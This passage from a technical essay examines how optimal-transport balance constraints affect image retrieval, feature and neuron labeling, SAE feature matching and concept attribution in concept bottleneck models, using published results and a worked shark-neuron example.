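exp((similarity + caption's adjustment + photograph's adjustment) / τ)

where τ controls the smoothing. A caption's adjustment is the same for every photograph, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Only the photographs' adjustments matter, and two captions can still retrieve the same photograph.

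An older method, Inverted Softmax, balances only the photographs' totals, by dividing each photograph's scores by their sum over all captions. This penalises photographs that match many captions, much as CLIP-Dissect penalises words that fit many neurons.

Both methods need all the captions in advance, but a search engine receives them one at a time. Captions from the training data can stand in for them, but these describe other photographs, so forcing them to spread evenly over the test photographs can give the wrong adjustments. Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization (DBSN) adds the training photographs to the table so that the training captions can match the photographs they describe. It then keeps only the adjustments for the test photographs.

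The table shows how often the first result was correct when CLIP searched Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Method | Using the test captions | Using training captions |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Inverted Softmax | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| Sinkhorn Normalization | 69.3% | 66.3% |
| DBSN | – | 67.1% |

Balance raised accuracy by 10.5 points when the test captions were available and by 8.3 points when they weren't. It also made the photographs appear more evenly in the results. The skewness of how often they appeared, which is high when a few photographs dominate, fell from 2.24 to 0.07 with Sinkhorn Normalization on the test captions.

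Flickr30k suits this method unusually well because its test set has 5,000 captions for 1,000 photographs, five for each, so every photograph is the correct answer equally often. Pan and colleagues also tried exact transport without smoothing, which assigned five captions to each photograph and reached 69.1% accuracy. When they allowed only one caption per photograph, accuracy fell to 16.2% because 4,000 captions got no photograph. On a video benchmark with one caption per video, the same one-to-one rule reached 48.1% accuracy, compared with 43.9% without adjustment.

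Balancing can also lower accuracy when the captions in the bank don't match the collection. On DiDeMo, another video benchmark, the first result was correct for 40.8% of captions without adjustment. Sinkhorn Normalization lowered this to 38.4% with a bank of validation captions and 39.6% with training captions. DBSN reached 39.8% with validation captions and 41.3% with training captions, so only DBSN with training captions improved on the unadjusted result.

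Flickr30k has the same number of captions for every photograph, but one label can correctly describe a hundred features, while many words in a vocabulary describe none. If CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words were shared equally across a layer of 2,048 neurons, each word would get about a tenth of a neuron, whether it described many neurons in the network or none.

### Where the totals come from

A balance constraint can set a different total for each label. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this, using optimal transport to match images to a fixed list of class names. CLIP is biased towards some names because of its training data, and the totals counteract this. When the totals were set to the true class frequencies, accuracy rose by an average of 4.9 points across 17 image datasets.

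The true frequencies are usually unknown, so Shin and colleagues also tested transport with frequencies estimated from ten labeled images per class and CLIP's own predictions. With these estimates, transport was less accurate than CLIP alone on 13 of the 17 datasets. On SUN397, a large collection of scenes, CLIP alone labeled 47.1% of images correctly. Transport raised this to 54.1% with the true frequencies but lowered it to 25.6% with the estimated ones.

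Forcing labels to be used equally often works well when the data has been arranged so that each label is correct equally often. Language models answering multiple-choice questions often favour a particular letter, such as A. Shin and colleagues shuffled the options, which makes each letter correct about equally often, and then balanced the model's answers across the letters. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 36.0% to 45.5%.

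They also prove that giving each image its most probable class solves the transport problem when the required total for each class is the number of images it receives this way. Choosing the best label for each feature therefore also solves a transport problem, with totals set by the choices themselves. A balance constraint replaces these totals with others, which helps only if the new totals are closer to the true ones. Estimating the totals by counting the best-match labels would be circular, because transport would then return the same labels.

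Biologists face a similar problem when they use transport to copy cell-type labels from one set of cells to another. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues, 2026) compares three choices of totals. The usual choice is to copy the cell-type frequencies of the labeled cells, even if the unlabeled tissue has a different mixture. The table shows the share of items labeled correctly in one set of cells and in Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in different styles.

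| Totals | Cells | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the labeled set | 39.3% | 43.7% |
| Equal for every class | 55.7% | 44.8% |
| True frequencies | 71.8% | 60.6% |

Equal totals helped here because the copied totals were so wrong. On another set of cells, equal totals lowered the share of cells with the right label from 47.7% to 34.6%, and from 47.2% to 6.9% for the most common type. Average recall over the cell types still rose, because the rare types gained. A study of balanced feature labels could likewise look successful while labeling fewer features correctly, if it gave each label equal weight regardless of how many features the label is true of.

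Errors from wrong totals can also be hard to notice. When a class had too little capacity for its items, the surplus mostly went to classes with room to spare rather than to similar ones. The largest class absorbed it in 30 of 33 cases, and the most similar class never did. The wrong labels kept 85% of the usual confidence, so low confidence wouldn't have revealed them. Letting the totals vary, as in the relaxed transport used for uneven clusters, recovered only part of the loss. On Office-Home, it raised recall for classes with too little capacity by 21 points, while using the true totals raised it by 37.

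### Three shark neurons

Three neurons from an image classifier illustrate how equal totals could affect feature labels. Hoang and colleagues tested their GPT-4V pipeline on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each neuron stands for a known class. Among the first ten neurons, the pipeline labeled those for great white shark, tiger shark and hammerhead "sharks". It labeled the stingray neuron "stingrays" and gave each of the other six its own label.

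"Sharks" is true of all three neurons, although "hammerheads" would be better for the third. Suppose a pipeline has to choose from three labels, and a scorer rates how well each one fits. These scores are invented:

| Neuron | "sharks" | "hammerheads" | "stingrays" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great white shark | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tiger shark | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Hammerhead | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Choosing the best label for each neuron gives "sharks" three times, for a total score of 2.4. If each label has to be used exactly once, the best of the six possible assignments has a total score of 1.8. It labels the great white neuron "sharks", the hammerhead neuron "hammerheads" and the tiger shark neuron "stingrays". Equal use therefore improves the hammerhead neuron's label but makes the tiger shark neuron's label false.

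A milder rule subtracts a penalty c for each use of a label after the first. Three assignments can win, depending on c:

| Assignment (great white, tiger, hammerhead) | Total after penalty | Wins when |
|---|---|---|
| sharks, sharks, sharks | 2.4 − 2c | c is below 0.1 |
| sharks, sharks, hammerheads | 2.3 − c | c is between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| sharks, stingrays, hammerheads | 1.8 | c is above 0.5 |

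Any penalty between 0.1 and 0.5 therefore gets all three right. The lower limit is how much the hammerhead neuron loses by switching from "sharks" to "hammerheads", and the upper limit is how much the tiger shark neuron loses by switching to "stingrays".

This penalty sets no target for how often a label should occur. It is the same c for the hundredth feature to use a label as for the second. "Plural nouns" could therefore keep all 101 of its features if it fits each one better than any unused label does by more than c. An equal-size rule would break up the group however well the label fits.

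But the penalty works only if the scores separate true labels from false ones by a wide enough margin. If the scorer had given "stingrays" 0.6 for the tiger shark neuron, c would have to be between 0.1 and 0.2. If it had given 0.75, no value of c would work, because as c increased, the tiger shark neuron would switch to the false label before the hammerhead neuron switched to its better one. A scorer that cannot tell sharks from stingrays might well score false labels this high. Harder counterexamples would help lower those scores.

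McCann proposes an adjusted score that divides each label's score by the number of features that share it. With the same scores as before, labeling all three neurons "sharks" would give (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8. Labeling only the first two "sharks" and the third "hammerheads" would give (0.9 + 0.8)/2 + 0.6 = 1.45. The assignment with the false "stingrays" label would still get 1.8, the highest total.

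In image search, by contrast, the adjustments usually impose balance only gently. Subtracting between 0.1 and 0.4 from every "sharks" score, and leaving the other labels' scores alone, would also get all three neurons right. The tiger shark neuron would be labeled "stingrays" only if the two labels' adjustments differed by at least 0.5.

### More information without more accuracy

Maximising label information would also select the false assignment. Label information is 0 bits when all three neurons are labelled "sharks", 0.92 bits when two are labelled "sharks" and one "hammerheads", and 1.58 bits when each label is used once, which is the only one of these assignments with a false label.

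Label information depends only on how many features carry each label, not on what the features do, so swapping labels between features doesn't change it. If the three neurons were labeled "stingrays", "hammerheads" and "sharks", in that order, two of the labels would be false, but the label information would still be 1.58 bits.

Shuffling the labels of the 722 features that McCann studied would leave only about 3% of the features with their original label on average, but the label information would still be 6.65 bits. Assigning the 235 labels at random and as evenly as possible would raise it to about 7.9 bits, so nearly random labels would score higher than the ones that researchers wrote after studying each feature.

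McCann recognises that a label can be true without identifying its feature. It is also possible for a set of labels to identify every feature without any of them being true. For example, if each feature were labelled with a unique serial number, the label information would be at its maximum. A reader with a list of the numbers could find any feature but would not know what it responds to.

Forcing balance does less harm in clustering than in labeling because clusters have no meaning in advance. When SeLa moves an image from cluster 1 to cluster 2 to keep the sizes equal, the network trains on the new assignment and its representations can change to fit it. A feature label already has a meaning in English, and the network doesn't change after labeling, so if a balance constraint assigns the label "stingrays" to a tiger shark neuron, the label will stay wrong.

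A useful objective would therefore have to measure how well each label fits, as the total score in the shark example does. Even then, the balance term can outweigh the fit, as it did when each label had to be used exactly once.

### Matching features with other features

Researchers already use optimal transport on SAE features, to find out which features in one SAE correspond to those in another. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, match features across the layers of a language model. Earlier methods compared the features' directions, but two layers can represent the same information in different directions. Cao and colleagues compare the contexts in which the features fire:

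1. For each feature, they find the tokens that activate it most strongly and weight each token by the strength of the activation. The weights add up to 1.
2. They represent all of these tokens by the model's activity at one layer, so that features from different layers become comparable.
3. They compute the lowest cost of moving one feature's weighted tokens onto the other's, where moving weight between similar contexts costs little.
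4. They match each feature to the one with the lowest cost.

Suppose one feature has 70% of its weight on text about dogs and 30% on text about cats, and another has 50% on each. Moving 20% of the first feature's weight from dogs to cats makes the two features the same, so the cost is low.

The fixed totals here are the weights of the tokens within each feature. Step 4 pairs each feature with its best match, and any number of features can share the same match. This makes sense if one layer has several features for a concept and another layer has only one.

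Cao and colleagues tested the matches by having a language model label both features of each pair and judge whether the labels meant similar things. The table compares their method with the best alternative for each pair of layers.

| Layers matched | Cao and colleagues | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 27.2% |
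| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 13.0% |

Label collapse could inflate these numbers. If the labeler calls two different features "plural nouns", the judge will count them as a correct match. Another test avoided labels by replacing features with their matches and measuring how well the language model still predicted text, but the methods scored almost the same. The best support comes from a third test, on features for adding two single-digit numbers. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced each match compared grids showing which sums activated each feature, and ranked this method's matches well above the others.

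The paper also uses the distances to group the features of a circuit into "supernodes", so that a diagram with 200 features becomes one with 20 groups, each with one label. The method is meant to give features shared labels, and equal-sized groups would make little sense because a circuit may use many features for one step and few for another.

When Suvorikova and colleagues compare whole SAEs, they do impose a total on each feature, based on its share of the squared activation. In one example, they trained several SAEs with 64 features on a tiny model that writes children's stories. Two features from different SAEs both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the transport plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's mass to the second, but this filled only 54.76% of the second feature's total. The rest came from other features, so the second feature could partially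 match several features at once.

With equal totals, a feature that sent 98.75% of its mass to one partner would leave almost no room there for other features. They would have to send their mass to other partners, even if that partner was also their best match. Suvorikova and colleagues describe equal totals as a special case of their method.

Even measured totals depend on the text. Switching from stories about animals to stories about families raised the average cost of matching the same SAEs by 2.6%, and changes in the features' totals accounted for 64% of that increase.

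No one could measure a label's total in this way. The right total for "plural nouns" is the number of features for which it is the best label, which is what we label features to find out.

An experiment on balanced labels would therefore need features whose correct labels are known, including some labels that several features share. The output neurons of an image classifier could provide these. Researchers could replace some of the class names with broader ones, such as "shark" for all three shark classes. By varying how many neurons correctly share a label, they could find the point at which forcing labels to be used evenly starts to make them less accurate.

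## Concept attribution with optimal transport

Nobody appears to have balanced feature labels, but some models use optimal transport to assign credit to concepts and fix in advance how much each concept receives. These models divide up a single image rather than a dictionary of features. They transport mass from the image's patches to named concepts such as "head" or "wings".

### Predicting through named concepts

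A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each concept on a list, then predicts the class from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. Each concept's credit for a prediction is its score times its weight. A user can correct a score that looks wrong and see whether the prediction changes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which named the design, relied on people to annotate the concepts in the training images. Many later versions instead use CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's name.

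A concept bottleneck model can classify accurately even when its concept names are meaningless. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and the model still reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet-100. Both of the model's steps were linear, so together they amounted to a single linear classifier, and the list of concepts hardly affected its accuracy. Tapli and colleagues fix this by adding a nonlinear step before the concept scores.

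*VLG-CBM* (2024) finds that a random concept layer is nearly as accurate as possible when each class can use many concepts, but much less accurate when each class can use only a few. This is one reason researchers often want credit to fall on few concepts.

### Matching patches to concepts

Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2025) try to fix a different problem in *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models*. Models find concepts in the wrong place, so they may locate a bird's head in the background, across the whole bird, or in another part of it. They blame the use of one representation for the whole image, and training data in which some things nearly always occur together, such as seabirds and water. They don't mention a few concepts receiving most of the attribution.

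Their model, DOT-CBM, computes a representation of each patch with DINOv2 and of each concept with CLIP's text encoder. Two small trained networks then adapt these representations so that they can be compared. The model solves

minimise Σ q_ij d_ij − ε H(Q), where patch i sends θ_i and concept j receives γ_j.

Here q_ij is the mass that patch i sends to concept j, and d_ij is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The entropy term H(Q) smooths the plan Q so that the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm can solve the problem.

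The totals are not simply equal:

- The patch totals θ are larger for patches that resemble the image as a whole, so the background sends less.
- The concept totals are γ_j = 1 − softmax(r)_j, where r_j measures how often concept j occurs in the same classes as other concepts. A concept that accompanies many others receives less.

The concept totals still stay close to equal. For M concepts, the formula's totals add up to M − 1, so they must be divided by M − 1 to match the patches' total of 1. No concept can then receive more than 1/(M − 1), which for 100 concepts is only 1% above an equal share. At most two concepts can lose half of that maximum.

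The finished plan also maps each concept to patches of the image. For the concept "head", the column q_1j, q_2j, … shows how much of its mass came from each patch. Earlier concept bottleneck models needed a separate tool for this, usually Grad-CAM, which traces a score back to regions of the image.

Xie and colleagues compared DOT-CBM with five earlier models, using the same concepts for all. To test localization, they drew a box around the strongest part of each map and measured average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true box enough.

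| Test | DOT-CBM | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy, CUB (200 bird species) | 85.4% | 82.1% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, AwA2 (50 animals) | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Localization, PartImageNet | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Localization, CUB | 53.5% | 45.2% |
| Localization, RIVAL-10 | 50.9% | 43.8% |
| Localization, PASCAL-Part | 44.2% | 35.8% |

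The earlier models' maps came from Grad-CAM, so part of the localization gap comes from the difference in how the maps were made. A test of DOT-CBM's components on CUB is more informative about the totals. In the last column, 1 means the predicted and true regions overlap perfectly.

| Version | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity without transport | 80.9% | 0.41 |
| Transport with equal totals | 81.8% | 0.49 |
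| Transport with DOT-CBM's totals | 84.9% | 0.61 |
| Full model, with losses that separate the representations | 85.4% | 0.66 |

Equal totals helped a little, but totals based on more information helped more. Much of the benefit may come from the patch totals. In another test, each bird species usually appeared on its own background colour in training, but much less often in testing. Accuracy was 49.7% with patch totals based on resemblance to the whole image, 36.9% without them, and 39.4% for the best earlier model.

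### Four patches of feathers

Suppose an image has four patches that all show feathers, and the only concepts are "feathers" and "wheels". Every patch is at distance 0.2 from "feathers" and 0.9 from "wheels". If there is no constraint on the total mass each concept receives, all the mass goes to "feathers". If the two totals must be equal, half of it goes to "wheels".

If no class has both feathers and wheels, DOT-CBM's own formula gives both concepts the same r, so each receives a total of ½. Because r comes from training-set statistics, these totals are the same for every image, whether or not it contains wheels.

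Training can't remove this mass. One of DOT-CBM's losses penalises high scores for absent concepts, so it may push "wheels" further from all four patches. But increasing all four distances by the same amount raises the transport cost of every permitted plan equally, so the best plan doesn't change. "Wheels" receives half the mass whether it is at distance 0.9 or 1.5.

The other two losses push patch representations away from each other and concept representations away from each other, which doesn't change the totals either. If the patches became slightly different, the plan would send the ones that looked least like feathers to "wheels". The map would then show wheels in a definite place, and a box drawn from it would look as convincing as any other, because the cut-off is 60% of the map's own maximum.

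A low score could still warn a reader that the wheels aren't there. DOT-CBM scores concept j as

σ(1 − smallest value of q_ij d_ij over the patches)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the example each patch sends ⅛ of the total mass to each concept, so "feathers" scores 0.726 and "wheels" 0.708. Even at the greatest possible distance, 2, "wheels" would score 0.68.

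A real image has 324 patches, and the smallest q_ij d_ij can't exceed 2/324, so the formula, taken literally, would give every concept a score between 0.730 and 0.731. The software presumably rescales something, because otherwise the loss could hardly train the model to distinguish present concepts from absent ones. But rescaling the scores would not reduce the mass on "wheels" in the map.

Models that don't use optimal transport also attribute absent concepts to images. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares images of the same class with and without a given concept. On two datasets, CLIP's average scores for the concept were almost identical in both groups, and the image without the concept scored higher 40–50% of the time. Other methods can do better. In an example from *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), the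 concept "a red face" gets almost no activation on a bird that doesn't have one.

A penalty on unequal totals would solve the problem on the map. With a penalty of strength β and no smoothing, each concept's share is proportional to exp(−distance/β).

| Rule for the concept totals | Share for "wheels" at distance 0.9 | At distance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 50% | 50% |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 33% | 21% |
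| Penalty, β = 0.25 | 6% | 0.5% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

With a penalty, pushing "wheels" away reduces its share, so the loss on absent concepts can work. The patch totals can stay fixed, so the plan accounts for every patch.

### Leaving layers unmatched

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, use such a one-sided constraint to find where a network stores a given variable. In one of their tasks, Gemma 2 2B reads that a banana is yellow and has to pick the letter next to "yellow" from four options. One variable is the position of the correct option, and another is its letter. PLOT works in four steps:

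1. It takes pairs of prompts and works out how the correct answer to the first would change if one variable took its value from the second.
2. It makes the corresponding change in the network, by replacing the activity at one site, such as a layer, with the activity from the second prompt. It records how the output changes.
3. It matches variables to sites by optimal transport, where the cost is low if their effects on the output are similar.
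4. It tests the best matches on other prompts. The score is how often the network's answer changes as the variable predicts.

With two variables and 26 layers, requiring equal totals on each side would make each variable send out ½ and each layer receive 1/26. Each variable would then have to be spread over at least 13 layers, even if only one layer carried it. A layer that matched both variables badly would receive as much as one that matched well, just as "wheels" receives its share at any distance. PLOT therefore fixes only the variables' totals, so each variable must still be matched to some layer. It penalises unequal totals for the layers but allows them, so an irrelevant layer can receive almost nothing.

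Chang and colleagues compared the two rules in five runs. For each variable, they tested the six layers with the most mass and kept the best.

| Layer totals | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | layer 6, 0% | layer 24, 97–99% |
| Penalised | layer 17 or 19, 69–78% | layer 24, 97–99% |

With fixed totals, the method selected a useless layer for the position in all five runs. This is unusually clear evidence that a balance constraint can do harm, because the two versions differed mainly in their rule for the totals. But the letter was unaffected, and fixed totals on both sides also worked well in two smaller tasks.

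The main results compare PLOT with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a separate model for each candidate layer to find the directions that carry a variable. PLOT can also be used to choose the layer first, so that DAS only needs to find the directions within it.

| Task | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | DAS on every layer or time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two pairs of objects | 99.3% in 4 seconds | – | 99.7% in 184 seconds |
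| Adding 4-bit numbers | 93.6% in 20 seconds | 99.1% in 15 seconds | 99.1% in 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice, Gemma 2 2B | 86.1% in 68 minutes | 87.5% in 25 minutes | 89.6% in 510 minutes |

Transport may not be essential. Chang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that spreads each variable over the sites according to similarity, with no totals for the sites. In a version of PLOT that works with blocks of neurons, the simpler rule scored 80.0%, compared with 83.3% for one-sided transport, and took a third of the time. Scores varied by 4 to 5 points between runs, so the 3.3-point difference is uncertain.

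### Credit that falls on a few concepts

The case for fixing each concept's total credit in advance would be stronger if a few concepts were often wrongly assigned most of the credit. Most of the published measurements come from researchers who regard concentrated credit as desirable.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, measured the share of total concept activity that belongs to the ten most active concepts. They compared their model with two earlier ones, CB-LLM and HI-Concept, on sorting news articles into four topics. They also removed the concepts that most supported each prediction and measured how much more its probability fell than when they removed the same number of concepts at random.

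| Model | Share of the top ten | Correlation between concepts | Extra fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their architecture, trained only for accuracy | 10% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Their full model | 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| CB-LLM | 32% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| HI-Concept | 99.8% | 0.67 | 0.83 |

All four models were 94–95% accurate. HI-Concept looks the most like a collapse because nearly all its activity is in ten concepts, and its concepts are strongly correlated. But its predictions do depend on the concepts they are attributed to, and a few concepts may be enough to separate four topics.

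How concentrated the activity is also depends on training choices. On a task with 28 emotions, adding one of the penalties that favour sparse activity raised the top ten concepts' share of activity from 7.6% to 13.0%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Adding a penalty meant to diversify the use of concepts instead raised the share to 16.2%.

*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) uses the Gini index to measure how unevenly credit is spread over concepts. The index is 0 when all concepts get equal credit and close to 1 when one concept gets all of it. The model combines concepts into eight nodes, and the weights in each node add up to 1. On CUB, with 226 concepts, the average index within a node was 0.98, compared with 0.32 to 0.48 for four other methods. An even split of credit over m of M concepts has an index of 1 − m/M, so 0.98 corresponds to about four concepts, and the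 other values correspond to between 117 and 154.

In CHOQOLATE, the concentration of weight reinforces itself during training. In a node that came to represent transport, "train" first gained weight at the expense of all the other concepts, and then related concepts gained weight too. Each update is proportional to a concept's current weight, so a concept that has lost nearly all its weight can hardly recover. Fixing each node's total weight doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the concepts' combined weight, not the weight of each concept.

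Kazmierczak and colleagues also varied a temperature setting that controls how concentrated the credit is. On a task of recognising types of places, raising the index from 0.38 to 0.83 lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 63.6%, but at 0.97 accuracy was 51.9%, probably because the model made too little use of concepts that would have helped. The temperature also affects how confident the predictions are, so concentration may not explain the whole drop.

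A model can use few concepts for each prediction but many across a dataset. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), an average of about five concepts explained most of each prediction, yet 2,572 concepts had non-zero weights on ImageNet and 271 on CUB. A model that used the same five concepts every time would look just as concentrated within each prediction. To tell the two apart, we also need to measure how attribution is spread over the whole dataset.

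Even then, a concept may dominate legitimately. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019) studies a network that sorts news by topic, and finds that some concepts correspond to many units and others to none. Concepts tended to have more units if they appeared more often in the training text or if hiding them from the network harmed its predictions more. Requiring equal totals for all concepts would reduce the credit given to those this network relies on most.
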